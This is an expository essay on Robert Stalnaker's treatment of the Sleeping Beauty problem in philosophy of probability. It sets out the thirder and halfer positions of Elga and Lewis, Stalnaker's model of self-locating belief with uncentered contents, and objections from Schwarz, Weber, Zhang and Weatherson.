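# Stalnaker's treatment of the Sleeping Beauty problem

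## The problem, and the answers of Elga and Lewis

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a person knows that she will be woken once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. When she wakes, she cannot tell what day it is. The problem is how confident she should then be that the coin landed heads. Robert Stalnaker, the philosopher who named the problem, answers that on Monday her degree of belief in heads should be 1/3, because waking lets her think about, and then rule out, a possibility that she could not single out on Sunday.

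Most published solutions agree with Stalnaker's answer of 1/3, and most of the others give 1/2. His reason for 1/3 is unusual, and goes against an assumption shared by Adam Elga and David Lewis, whose exchange in 2000 and 2001 set the terms of the debate.

### The experiment

On Sunday, researchers explain the whole procedure to Beauty, who is perfectly rational, and put her to sleep. On Monday they wake her briefly and put her back to sleep. A fair coin determines what happens on Tuesday. If it lands heads, she sleeps through the day. If it lands tails, they erase her memory of the Monday waking and wake her again. The two wakings feel exactly alike, and she can't tell the date from her surroundings. On Wednesday she wakes for good and the experiment ends. When she wakes on Monday, how strongly should she believe that the coin landed heads?

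Authors differ slightly over how the researchers use the drug. Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, has them give it to Beauty after every waking, which resets her beliefs to what they were just before she first fell asleep. Weatherson (2011), in *Stalnaker on Sleeping Beauty*, has them erase only her memory of the Monday waking, and only if the coin lands tails. This makes no difference to most analyses. The drug does not have to exist, as long as Beauty believes the researchers have it.

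Weatherson also points out that the story raises four questions, about Beauty's degree of belief on Sunday, Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Nearly everyone answers 1/2 for Sunday. Most authors treat Monday and Tuesday as one question, because Beauty cannot tell the two days apart, and ignore Wednesday. Stalnaker asks specifically about Monday.

### Credence, conditionalization and centered worlds

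A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The standard rule for changing credences is conditionalization. When someone learns E, their new credence in any claim A should equal their old credence in A given E.

P_new(A) = P_old(A given E) = P_old(A and E) / P_old(E)

Someone who has rolled a fair die without looking has credence 1/6 that it shows a six. If she learns that the number is even, her credence rises to (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3. If she learns only something she was already certain of, she divides by 1, so none of her credences change.

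That last point is behind the intuition that Beauty's credence in heads should stay at 1/2. She was certain on Sunday that she would wake on Monday, so nothing surprises her when she does. But her situation on Monday, considered by itself, leaves three possibilities: Monday and heads, Monday and tails, or Tuesday and tails. If these three deserve equal credence, heads gets 1/3. Weatherson describes the puzzle as a conflict between a "static" demand, that her credence should fit what she knows at the time, and a "dynamic" one, that it should be a sensible revision of her earlier credence.

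A further complication concerns what kind of thing Beauty is uncertain about. Philosophers often treat a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, where a possible world is a complete way for things to be. "The coin landed heads" fits this treatment easily because it is an uncentered proposition, one whose truth does not vary with who thinks it or when. "It is Monday" does not seem to fit, because in a single world where the coin lands tails, Beauty would be right to think it at her first waking and wrong to think it at her second.

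Lewis had proposed a remedy in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), where he took the objects of belief to be sets of centered worlds. A centered world is a possible world together with a marked person and a marked time. The object of the belief that it is Monday is then the set of centered worlds whose marked time falls on a Monday. Credences can spread over centered worlds just as they do over ordinary ones, and Lewis remarked in the paper that the change would make very little difference to decision theory.

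Self-locating beliefs raise a problem for conditionalization as time passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) gives the example of a professor who is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon. Half an hour later he has to give up that certainty, but conditionalization cannot account for the change because it never lowers a credence of 1. The rule suits questions whose answers do not change, such as the atomic number of lead, but Lewis's centered propositions can be true at one moment and false at the next. Sleeping Beauty is a hard case of this kind because Beauty loses track of the time, and the time is relevant to how the coin landed.

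### Where the problem came from

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff devised cases of this type in unpublished work in the mid-1980s. In his experiments, which ran for many days, a coin toss determined whether the subject was woken every day or only once, on a day chosen at random. Zuboff (1990) later published this work in *One Self*, where he argued that one person can have two duplicate bodies and experience both of their awakenings.

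The economists Piccione and Rubinstein included a two-day version of the problem as Example 5 in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), a study of decision-makers who forget. They set out two rules for what such a person should believe, which give the two answers that philosophers have argued over since. The first sets the credence in each waking equal to its share of all wakings if the situation were repeated many times, which gives 1/3 to each of the three wakings. The second fixes the probability of each complete course of events and then divides it evenly among the wakings in it, which gives 1/2 to the single heads waking and 1/4 to each of the two tails wakings.

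Piccione and Rubinstein gave a further motivation for the equal split. Pairing each result of the coin with each of the two times gives four combinations, which one may treat as equally likely. When the decision-maker finds that she has a decision to make, she can rule out one of the four, and the remaining three get 1/3 each. Stalnaker's derivation uses the same arithmetic, but he gives a different account of what the four possibilities are. Piccione and Rubinstein adopted the first rule for their paper, called the second reasonable as well, and had no firm view about which was right.

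In the first footnote of his paper, Elga credits Stalnaker with the name "Sleeping Beauty" and adds that Stalnaker first learned of such examples from Zuboff's unpublished work. People were already arguing about the problem under that name in the Usenet group rec.puzzles in 1999. The philosophical literature grew rapidly after Elga's paper appeared a year later.

### The argument for one third

A quick argument for 1/3 is that over many runs of the experiment, about a third of all wakings follow heads. Elga mentions this and then gives a more careful argument that does not rely on repeating the experiment or on bets. He labels the three situations Beauty might be in.

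- H1: the coin gives heads and it is Monday.
- T1: the coin gives tails and it is Monday.
- T2: the coin gives tails and it is Tuesday.

Suppose first that the researchers told her, after she woke, that the coin landed tails. She would then know that she was in T1 or T2. Her experience is exactly the same in both, and so are the ordinary propositions that are true, so even a very restricted principle of indifference requires her to divide her credence equally between them. Her credences after hearing "tails" should match her earlier credences given tails, so she should already have had P(T1) = P(T2) before she was told.

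The other step compares H1 with T1. The researchers need the coin only to decide whether to wake Beauty on Tuesday, so they could toss it on Monday night, after the first waking. Elga holds that this change should not affect her credence, and he supposes that she knows the toss is still to come. If the researchers then tell her that it is Monday, she knows that she is in H1 or T1. Her credence that she is in H1 is then her credence that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land heads, which should be 1/2. By the same reasoning as before, P(H1 given H1 or T1) = 1/2, and therefore P(H1) = P(T1).

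All three credences are now equal and add up to 1, so each is 1/3. Beauty is in H1 exactly when the coin lands heads, so her credence in heads is also 1/3. People who accept this answer are called thirders.

Elga holds that Beauty's credence in heads should drop from 1/2 to 1/3 even though she gains no new information, by which he means evidence that rules out possible worlds she had not already ruled out. He also denies that she has suffered any cognitive lapse, since nobody has given her the drug yet on Monday morning. He explains the drop by arguing that the time has become relevant to the outcome of the coin toss. On Sunday, learning the exact minute would not have changed her credence in heads. When she wakes, her credence in heads is 1/2 on the supposition that it is Monday and 0 on the supposition that it is Tuesday. Her overall credence is the average of the two, weighted by her credence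 in each day: (2/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 0) = 1/3.

Elga accepts that his answer violates Reflection, Bas van Fraassen's principle that one's present credence should match the credence one expects to have later. On Sunday Beauty has credence 1/2 in heads, but she is certain that on Monday her credence will be 1/3, even though she will have gained no new information and suffered no cognitive lapse. Elga presents the case as a new kind of counterexample to Reflection, and as evidence that centered worlds raise a question about updating that Lewis did not address in his 1979 remark.

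### Lewis's reply

Lewis answered in *Sleeping Beauty: Reply to Elga* (2001). He agreed that T1 and T2 deserve equal credence, but he rejected the step about Monday. He started instead from the premise that only new and relevant evidence should change Beauty's credence in heads. When she wakes, she learns that she is now in H1, T1 or T2, but Lewis argued that this centered evidence has no bearing on how the coin lands. Her credence in heads therefore stays at 1/2, which makes Lewis a halfer. Her credence in T1 and T2 is 1/4 each.

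A problem arises when the researchers tell her that it is Monday. Conditionalizing on this rules out T2 and raises her credence in heads to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

| Beauty's credence | Thirder answer | Lewis's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads and Monday | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Tails and Monday | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Tails and Tuesday | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Heads, once she knows it is Monday | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Lewis accepted the credence of 2/3, though it is an uncomfortable one to have about a fair coin that has not yet been tossed. He held that credence should match the known chance of an event only if one has no evidence that bears on the outcome in some other way, such as a reliable tip from the future. He counted "it is Monday" as evidence of that sort because it gives Beauty information about the future, namely that she is not now in it.

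If Beauty's credence in heads on waking is h, and she gives the two tails wakings equal credence, then conditionalizing on being told that it is Monday makes her credence in heads 2h / (1 + h). Her credence therefore cannot be 1/2 both on waking and after she learns that it is Monday. If h is 1/2, her Monday credence is 2/3, and if her Monday credence is 1/2, h must be 1/3. Elga kept the Monday credence equal to the coin's chance of 1/2 and accepted that her credence changes on waking without new information. Lewis kept her credence at 1/2 on waking and accepted that it departs from the coin's chance once she learns that it is Monday.

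Betting seems to favor the thirder, though not decisively. Piccione and Rubinstein had already noticed that someone with the credences 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 will accept a bet that pays $1.10 if the coin landed heads and costs $1 otherwise. If she is offered the bet at every waking, she will win $1.10 half the time and lose $2 half the time, an average loss of 45 cents. A halfer can reply that tails doubles her stake, and that a bettor who counts both losses will decline the bet even if her credence in heads is 1/2.

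### The assumption Stalnaker questions

Elga and Lewis describe Beauty's uncertainty in the same way. Elga writes that T1 and T2 differ only in where Beauty is located within the actual world, not in which possible world is actual, and he suggests Lewis's centered worlds for a more technical treatment. Lewis's reply also depends on dividing what she learns into centered and uncentered evidence. Both conclude that waking tells Beauty nothing new about which world is actual, but they disagree about whether her credence in heads may change anyway.

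Stalnaker rejects that conclusion. In *Another Attempt to Put Sleeping Beauty to Rest*, Stalnaker (2009) compares the problem to Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle that divided decision theorists into causal and evidential camps. He finds the real interest of both puzzles in the frameworks that people build to handle them. He wants to change the common framework for Sleeping Beauty in a way he calls "only subtly different from the standard formulation". According to *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models*, he holds that centered worlds are needed to characterize a person's state of belief, but that what she believes is always an ordinary, uncentered proposition.

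This means that if Beauty doesn't know what day it is, she doesn't know which world is actual. Schwarz explains in *Stalnaker on self-location II* that her particular thought on waking is distinct from any similar thought she has on another day, so a world where this thought occurs on Monday differs from a world where it occurs on Tuesday. If that is right, Beauty can gain new information on waking even by Elga's strict definition, and the thirder no longer has to explain why her credence changes without new information.

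Stalnaker worked this out in several places, whose dates are slightly confusing.

- *Our Knowledge of the Internal World* (2008) is the main statement. Batty, who reviewed the book, notes that it began as the John Locke Lectures at Oxford in 2007. Its central case is Frank Jackson's Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about color but has never seen any, and Sleeping Beauty is one of several supporting examples.
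- "Responses to Stoljar, Weatherson and Boghossian" appeared online in *Philosophical Studies* in September 2010. It is his reply to a symposium on the book, to which Weatherson contributed the paper on Sleeping Beauty.
- Stalnaker (2011), in *The essential contextual*, adapts centered worlds to explain how people tell each other who and where they are. He cites this chapter elsewhere as a work of 2010.
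- "Another Attempt to Put Sleeping Beauty to Rest" is in a volume dated 2009, but it cites both of the preceding papers, one of them with its online date of 2 September 2010. He must have finished it after that.

In a footnote to the last of these, Stalnaker says that he has discussed the problem three times before and will probably write about it again, since "I don't believe I have succeeded in putting the problem to rest".

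## How Stalnaker models beliefs about who and when one is

Stalnaker's model is a revision of the one Lewis proposed in 1979. He keeps Lewis's centered worlds but gives them a different job.

### Lewis's two gods

On Lewis's account, the object of every belief is a set of centered worlds, so to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. This covers both beliefs about one's own place in the world and ordinary beliefs about the world. Someone who believes that she wrote Hume's *Treatise* ascribes to herself the property of having written it, and someone who believes only that Hume wrote it ascribes to herself the property of living in a world where he did.

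Lewis argued for it with a story about two gods, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in full. Both gods know which possible world they live in, so they know every uncentered proposition that is true there. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis suggested that they might see every part of their world equally well, and so be unable to tell where they are looking from.

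If one of the gods found out which mountain was his, he would learn something, but not a new uncentered proposition, because he already knew all the true ones. Lewis concluded that some knowledge is not knowledge of uncentered propositions. In his terms, each god has two open possibilities in the same world, one centered on each god. On his account, Beauty's uncertainty between the Monday and Tuesday wakings that follow tails has the same form.

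### What the centers are for

Stalnaker thinks the gods' situation, as Lewis describes it, is impossible. If all beliefs are uncentered, a god who is unsure of his own place must also be unsure which world is actual.

Stalnaker's model still starts from centered worlds. As Schwarz sets it out, the open possibilities for a person *a* at time *t* in world *w* are the triples (*w′*, *t′*, *a′*) for which she cannot rule out being *a′* at *t′* in *w′*. Lewis could accept all of this. Stalnaker differs from him by adding a condition, which *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* labels "Stalnaker's constraint". In what follows, *c* stands for a center and R for the relation between a believer's actual position and her open possibilities.

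If (c₁, w) R (c₂, x) and (c₁, w) R (c₃, x), then c₂ = c₃.

Under this constraint, a believer never has two open possibilities that differ only in where she is within one world. Each of Lewis's gods would have two such possibilities, so the constraint rules out such gods.

The same paper illustrates the model with Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac in a story by the philosopher John Perry. Lingens is lost in the Stanford library, where he reads a biography of himself without realizing it is about him. A simple version of the model represents his ignorance of who he is as ignorance of which of two possible worlds is actual. If he notices that he is hungry, the two possibilities are as follows. In the actual world, he is Lingens, and Lingens is hungry. In the other world, he is Perry, and Perry is hungry but Lingens is not. The person at the center is hungry in both worlds, so Lingens knows that he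 himself is hungry. He does not know that Lingens is hungry, because Lingens is hungry in only one of them.

Stalnaker writes in his 2008 book, as quoted by Schwarz, that the centers serve "to link the believer, and the time of belief, to the possible worlds" that the believer takes to be open. They do not add further information for her to be right or wrong about. Schwarz makes the contrast with Lewis precise by splitting a set of centered worlds into two parts. The first records which worlds might be actual, and the second records where the believer might be in each of them. Lewis's account allows her to be uncertain about either, but Stalnaker's constraint gives her only one possible position in each world, so all her uncertainty is about which world is actual.

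In *Context* (2014), Stalnaker uses these links to model beliefs about other people's beliefs. Perry is talking to Bob and comes to think that Bob has mistaken him for another philosopher, Fred Dretske. In the worlds Bob believes possible, Bob is talking to Dretske. Perry can truly say "Bob believes that I am Fred Dretske", although Perry has no doubt about who he is. Interpreting "I" here requires knowing which person in Bob's worlds Perry counts as himself, and Stalnaker uses the centers to record this. Schwarz is not sure the centers are necessary even here. One could say more simply that "I" refers to whoever Bob is talking to in each world.

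### This god and this waking

If the gods are uncertain which world is actual, there must be at least two candidates. Stalnaker's two worlds are qualitatively identical. Each contains a god who throws manna from the tallest mountain and a god who throws thunderbolts from the coldest. The worlds differ only in which god is which. This difference requires haecceities. A haecceity is the property of being a particular thing, which nothing else could have, whatever its qualities.

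Schwarz worked through the case of the two gods, A and B, in *Stalnaker on self-location* (2008). In world W, A lives on the tallest mountain and B on the coldest. In world V, their homes are swapped.

| | Open possibilities at first | After learning that W is actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| God A | A in W, A in V | A in W |
| God B | B in W, B in V | B in W |

Neither god ever has more than one position in W, or more than one in V, that he might occupy for all he knows. When A discovers that he lives on the tallest mountain, he rules out V, which is an ordinary discovery about which world is actual.

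Schwarz had taken Stalnaker to assume that every thinker knows infallibly which haecceity is his own, but he later withdrew this part of his reading. In *Modeling a perspective on the world* (2016), which Schwarz read before it was published, Stalnaker allows that someone who does not know whether she is A or B has open possibilities centered on B. The treatment of the gods does not depend on the infallibility assumption, because it requires only two worlds and a single position for each god in each world.

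Stalnaker treats Beauty's question "Is it Monday?" the same way, as a question about when her present thought occurs. In Weatherson's version, when Beauty says "It is Monday", she expresses a singular proposition about this very waking, not about whatever waking fits some description. Where Lewis has one tails world with two centers, Stalnaker has two tails worlds, one where this waking is the Monday one and another where it is the Tuesday one.

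The proposition that this waking is on a Monday is informative, unlike "Monday is Monday". It also keeps the same truth value from one day to the next, because the date of the waking is fixed. Beauty could therefore wonder on Wednesday whether she had been right about it. Weatherson gives an everyday example. He wakes at night, believes that it is midnight, and suspects the next morning that he was wrong. He knows that it is not midnight now, because the sun is up, but he doubts whether the earlier belief was true when he had it. Stalnaker can let him think about that belief directly, whereas a follower of Lewis has to pick it out by a description, which may fit several half-remembered beliefs or none.

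Weatherson also points out that people can be as unsure about others as about themselves. Someone who sees a couple kissing on an old videotape may wonder who they are and when they kissed. Weatherson represents these doubts by adding a woman, a man and a time to a world without haecceities. One can calculate with such combinations without deciding whether they are possible worlds in their own right, so the model depends less on contested metaphysics. Lewis's contents, by comparison, concern only qualities, and his centers help only with doubts about oneself and the present.

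Schwarz raises a doubt about the version in terms of thoughts, because the sentence "Beauty believes that it is Monday" does not mention any thought of hers and could be true while she is not thinking about the date. This doubt applies less to Weatherson's version, which is about the waking itself.

### Why Stalnaker wants uncentered beliefs

Stalnaker's main reason is that beliefs have to be comparable between people and over time. In a 1999 passage that Weber quotes in *Being at the Centre*, Stalnaker says he wants the contents of beliefs to help explain "persistence and change of belief, agreement and disagreement between believers", and communication.

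Suppose Lingens says "I am sad" and a friend believes him. On Stalnaker's account, they now believe the same thing, that Lingens is sad. If Lingens thinks the next day "I was sad yesterday", he has kept his belief. Lewis's account does not give these results so directly. For Lewis, the content of Lingens's belief is the property of being sad, so a friend who took over that content would come to believe that she herself was sad.

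Another of Stalnaker's reasons is that conditionalization works badly when something can be true at noon and false at one o'clock, as the case of the professor watching the clock showed. Singular propositions about particular times and events do not change from true to false over time, so a believer can start with her old credences in them and conditionalize on new evidence.

Stalnaker developed the point about communication in *The essential contextual*. He observes there that even the amnesiacs in the philosophical examples can talk to other people about who they might be, and he modifies Lewis's framework to represent what the speakers in such a conversation jointly take for granted.

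Lingens might wrongly believe that he is Gustav Lauben. He knows that Lingens and Lauben are different people, so Lingens is not identical to Lauben in any of his open worlds. When he says "I am sad", his open worlds are ones where Lauben is producing this sentence and is sad. Stalnaker then reinterprets what Lingens expresses as the proposition that the person producing this utterance is sad. This proposition is still uncentered because it concerns a particular utterance.

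None of these reasons is conclusive, because followers of Lewis have found other ways to describe communication. Andy Egan and Sarah Moss say that speakers can assert ordinary propositions that are suitably related to their centered beliefs. Weber says that the hearer takes the speaker's words to be true of the speaker's position, works out how that position is related to her own, and infers something about herself, such as that the person talking to her is sad. Stalnaker's picture is simpler if it works in general, but Weber denies that it does.

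### Can two people share a belief about oneself?

Weber (2015), in *Indexical Beliefs and Communication*, argues that one can keep uncentered beliefs only by giving up the simple account of communication that motivates them. In *Being at the Centre*, he restates the argument as a dilemma about the proposition that Stalnaker assigns to Lingens's belief "I am sad". If other people can believe this proposition in the ordinary way, from the outside, then it seems that Lingens could also believe it that way without realizing that he himself is sad, and the proposition does not capture his belief about himself. If only Lingens can believe it, then nobody else can learn it from him.

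Weber argues that moving to propositions about utterances does not help. Before he spoke, Lingens presumably already believed that he was sad, so his belief was not about his utterance. If it was instead about one of his own thoughts, then what he says differs from what he believes. Weber also finds it implausible that people can think about themselves only by way of their thoughts.

Stalnaker's reply would probably draw on his externalism, the view that what someone believes depends partly on their surroundings. In the 2008 book, a man called Daniels tells Lingens who he is, and both of them rule out the worlds where this person is not Rudolf Lingens. Daniels can do so because he is standing in front of Lingens. Schwarz also describes how Stalnaker treats the case of the physicist Ernst Mach, who once saw a shabby man in a mirror without realizing it was himself. On Stalnaker's account,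 Mach believes only that whoever is over there is shabby, not that Mach in particular is.

This blocks the outside route to the belief in Mach's case, but it makes the content of a belief depend on whether the believer is confused about who is who. Schwarz argues that Stalnaker then has no stable middle ground. If people have very few singular beliefs, a hearer will often learn something descriptive that the speaker did not believe, such as that the person speaking to her is sad. If people have singular beliefs about everything they can describe, many people have contradictory beliefs. Daniels might think that the inventor of the zipper was Hungarian and that the American who filed a certain patent was not, without knowing that they were the same man.

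Weber and Schwarz seem to be right that the simple account does not cover every conversation, though it still works when nobody is mistaken about any of the people involved. Their objection also weakens Stalnaker's treatment of Beauty only a little, since she is not trying to tell anyone anything. A related difficulty about time is more relevant to her case. Schwarz notes that "It will rain tomorrow", said yesterday, and "It is raining today" express different beliefs on Stalnaker's account if yesterday's speaker could think of today only as the following day. In that case, beliefs about a coming day do not simply carry over when the day arrives, and Beauty wakes on a day that was still to come when she formed her earlier beliefs.

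### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz raises a more general objection in his later post. He imagines two ideally rational agents, A and B, who live in the same world and start with no information. They gather evidence until they know everything, including who they are. Each then has one possibility left, the actual world centered on that agent. Gathering evidence only removes possibilities, so A's final possibility was open to her from the start. Stalnaker's constraint implies that the same world centered on B was not open to her. So before A had any evidence, she already knew that if the world was like this, she was A, while B was already certain of being B in that case.

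For Lewis this would be mysterious, since neither agent has evidence the other lacks. Schwarz answers on Stalnaker's behalf that the centers record how a believer is connected to the worlds she considers, and are not hypotheses about which an agent could gather evidence. Schwarz still finds the result plainly wrong. Stalnaker might dismiss agents without information as science fiction, but many versions of Bayesian epistemology, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities, start from the credences such an agent should have. The objection therefore counts against the model as a general theory of rational belief. It has less force for Beauty, who knows a great deal about who and where she is when she goes to sleep on Sunday.

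Action raises a problem even in less extreme cases. Two people want to meet, and both know that to do so, one of them must turn left and the other right. They have the same uncentered beliefs and desires, yet they should turn in different directions. Lewis can easily explain this, because one believes "I should turn left" and the other believes "I should turn right", and on his view these beliefs have different contents.

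Weber makes a similar point with Lewis's gods. Suppose both have found out which mountain is theirs. Only one world is now open to either of them, so they believe the same uncentered propositions, as the right-hand column of the table shows. But each has a different belief about where he is.

The centers distinguish the two gods, and they could also distinguish the two walkers. In his earlier post, Schwarz suggested a rule that would do this, on which an action is rational for a person if the worlds where that person performs it have higher expected utility than the worlds where that person does something else. The rule gives the right result for both walkers, but it makes rational choice depend on who the believer is as well as on what she believes and wants. Schwarz complains that Stalnaker hardly discusses the problem and never explains how the links are meant to solve it, while Lewis's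 contents solve it without any change to decision theory. So the model can probably accommodate action, but with a more complicated theory of choice.

### Deciding on two days

Stalnaker's own argument, which Schwarz quotes from *Context*, is about action. In his example, someone knows that she will be in similar situations on Monday and Tuesday and will have to make a decision on each day, but she cannot tell which day it is. When she decides how to act, she makes it true that she acts that way in every possibility open to her. If the possibility that it is Monday and the possibility that it is Tuesday were two positions in one world, deciding to go left would seem to settle that she goes left on both days. But she is not now deciding what to do on the other day. Stalnaker infers that the two possibilities must belong to different worlds, and he presents the argument as decisive.

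Schwarz agrees that she decides only for today, but he thinks Stalnaker lists a Lewisian's possibilities wrongly. She knows there are two choices to make, so a possibility has to specify what she does on Monday, what she does on Tuesday, and which day it is now. If she can go left or right on each day, that makes eight possibilities. Once she decides to go left today, four remain.

| Today | Choice on Monday | Choice on Tuesday |
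| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | Left | Left |
| Monday | Left | Right |
| Tuesday | Left | Left |
| Tuesday | Right | Left |

Her decision rightly leaves the other day's choice open. The course of events in which she goes left on both days appears twice, once with Monday as today and once with Tuesday. Lewis can count these as two positions in a single world without absurdity, though Stalnaker excludes uncertainty between positions in the same world. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer Stalnaker's constraint. The better argument for the constraint is that it lets conditionalization apply to beliefs about what day it is, which the Sleeping Beauty problem tests directly.

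## How the model leads to one third

On Stalnaker's account, when Beauty wakes on Monday she becomes able to think about the particular waking she is having, which she could not single out on Sunday. Weatherson reconstructs the argument of the 2008 book from this starting point. Here *a* is Monday's waking, H is the proposition that the coin landed heads, and M is the proposition that *a* is on Monday, which Beauty would express on Monday by saying "It is Monday".

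### The derivation

On Sunday, Beauty cannot distinguish worlds that differ only in whether M is true, so she has no credence in M at all, not even a low one. She can distinguish only H and not-H, and her credence in each is 1/2.

When she wakes, each of the two possibilities divides in two, because she can now ask whether *a* is on Monday. She then has to spread her old credences over the four finer possibilities, a step called calibration. Stalnaker's answer requires her to give each a credence of 1/4, so her credence in heads is still 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 at this stage.

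She also knows from the rules of the experiment that if the coin landed heads, this waking cannot be on Tuesday. She therefore rules out "H and not M" and conditionalizes on what is left.

P(H given "not-H or M") = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 1/3

| Possibility | Sunday | After calibration | After ruling out "H and not M" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H and M | 1/2 for H as a whole | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| H and not M | (not distinguished) | 1/4 | 0 |
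| Not-H and M | 1/2 for not-H as a whole | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not-H and not M | (not distinguished) | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Elga reached the same numbers, but he had to suppose that the researchers could toss the coin on Monday night. Stalnaker's derivation also works if they toss it on Sunday, and the drop from 1/2 to 1/3 comes entirely from ordinary conditionalization. However, the result depends on the equal split. If Beauty instead assigned all her credence in heads to "H and M", her credence in heads would stay at 1/2 after she ruled out "H and not M".

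In *Another Attempt to Put Sleeping Beauty to Rest*, Stalnaker calls his setup of the problem "different in a way that I think is important". The difference matters here because in his setup all of Beauty's possibilities are different worlds, so she can eliminate one as she would any other hypothesis about what the world is like.

### What Beauty learns

Halfers object that waking tells Beauty nothing. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, restates the objection as part of a defense of the answer 1/2 in both the ordinary problem and a version with a quantum coin. Beauty was certain to wake however the coin landed, so the probability of waking is 1, and it is also 1 given heads. Bayes' theorem then gives

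P(H given Wake) = P(Wake given H) × P(H) / P(Wake) = (1 × 1/2) / 1 = 1/2.

Zhang adds that a thirder who uses the same theorem needs P(Wake given H) / P(Wake) to be 2/3. That seems to imply that Beauty might not wake at all if the coin lands heads, which contradicts the rules of the experiment.

The calculation is correct if "Wake" means that Beauty wakes at some time. For Stalnaker, she also learns a singular proposition. This is easiest to see if the proposition is about a particular day, as in the version Schwarz gave in 2008. Beauty wakes and thinks "I am awake today". On Sunday she was certain that she would be awake on some day of the experiment, but heads guarantees this for only one of the two days. If she sets aside that she is awake, today might be a Tuesday that she sleeps through after heads. If the four combinations of coin result and day have equal weight, the probability that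 she is awake today is 1/2 given heads and 3/4 overall. Dividing the first by the second gives 2/3, the ratio that Zhang finds strange. This ratio does not imply that heads might leave her asleep on both days.

In Weatherson's version, where the proposition is about the waking, Beauty could express what she has learned by saying "If the coin landed heads, this is Monday". Weatherson reports that Stalnaker takes this as a reason to think she does learn something. A better reply for the halfer is about how she should have calibrated her credences, and it doesn't depend on her learning nothing. Beauty knew on Sunday that there would be no Tuesday waking after heads, so the halfer can ask why she should ever have given any credence to a world where the coin landed heads and this very waking is on Tuesday.

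Zhang thinks thirders repeat a mistake made by the eighteenth-century mathematician d'Alembert, who thought the chance of getting heads at least once in two tosses was 2/3. D'Alembert reasoned that the game ends if the first toss lands heads, which leaves three outcomes (heads, tails then heads, tails then tails), and he treated them as equally likely. The first actually has a chance of 1/2, and the others 1/4 each. But Stalnaker starts with four possibilities and gets his three equal credences after Beauty eliminates one, so the comparison works against him only if the eliminated possibility never deserved any credence.

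Zhang also repeats Marc Burock's objection that Elga gives Beauty extra information by moving the toss to Monday night. The objection does not affect Stalnaker, who does not need to move the toss.

### Reflection and the Monty Hall problem

Beauty can predict on Sunday that her credence in heads will be 1/3 on Monday, so Stalnaker's answer violates Reflection, as Elga's does. C. S. Jenkins and Joseph Halpern have both argued that the violation is a sign of fallacious reasoning, and they compare it to a well-known mistake about the Monty Hall problem.

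In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens a door that she did not pick and that has no prize behind it. If she conditionalizes only on the fact that the prize is not behind that door, her credence in her own door rises from 1/3 to 1/2. But she could have predicted this rise, because she knew all along that he would open a losing door. The usual diagnosis is that she should conditionalize on the host's having opened that particular door, which leaves her credence at 1/3. Beauty's change of mind is just as predictable, and the critics find it just as bizarre.

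Weatherson replies that the cases differ because Beauty's credences violate Reflection at some point whichever answer she gives. He considers Wednesday, when she wakes for good and thinks back to her previous waking, *b*. During *b*, as far as she knew, it could have been Monday after heads, Monday after tails, or Tuesday after tails. Once she knows that it is Wednesday, she can rule out Monday after tails, because if the coin landed tails, *b* was on Tuesday. She has forgotten nothing since *b*, so she should simply conditionalize.

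| | Thirder, during *b* | Thirder, Wednesday | Halfer, during *b* | Halfer, Wednesday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, *b* on Monday | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Tails, *b* on Monday | 1/3 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Tails, *b* on Tuesday | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The thirder's credence in heads returns to (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2. The halfer's rises to (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3, which Beauty could also have predicted on Sunday. Dividing the halfer's tails credence differently between the two wakings prevents this rise only in one case. If she gives credence *x* to "tails, and *b* is on Monday", her Wednesday credence in heads is (1/2) / (1 − *x*), which equals 1/2 only if *x* is 0. She would then have to be certain, each time she woke, that if the coin had landed tails it was Tuesday.

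Weatherson considers the two violations equally bad. The halfer's violation is arguably more awkward, because by Wednesday the experiment is over and Beauty knows the date, yet she still favors heads on the toss of a fair coin. The thirder's credence differs from 1/2 only while she is unsure what day it is.

However, the argument works only if Beauty remembers *b* on Wednesday, which she does in Weatherson's version but not in Elga's, where the researchers give her the drug after every waking. A halfer could also deny that Beauty should conditionalize. "Double halfers", whose view Zhang describes and rejects, keep the credence in heads at 1/2 both on waking and after Beauty learns that it is Monday. One of them, Mikaël Cozic, replaces conditionalization with imaging, a rule that moves the credence in an eliminated possibility to the remaining one most like it. On Wednesday, imaging would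 presumably move the halfer's 1/4 credence in the eliminated tails possibility to the other tails possibility and leave heads at 1/2. But a halfer who adopts imaging can no longer argue from Bayes' theorem, as Zhang does.

Weatherson also explains why Reflection might fail for someone who reasons well. He draws on Rachael Briggs's finding that conditionalizing guarantees Reflection only for people who know what their evidence is. His example, from Hyun Song Shin and Timothy Williamson, has three states, each with a prior credence of 1/3. In state 1, the agent's evidence will rule out state 3. In state 2, it will rule out both of the others, and in state 3 it will rule out state 1. If she conditionalizes, her credence in state 2 rises to 1/2, 1 or 1/2 respectively. She knows beforehand that it will rise whatever happens, but it is hard to say what she should do instead of conditionalizing.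 This happens because in state 1 she cannot tell that she isn't in state 2, so she doesn't know how much her evidence rules out.

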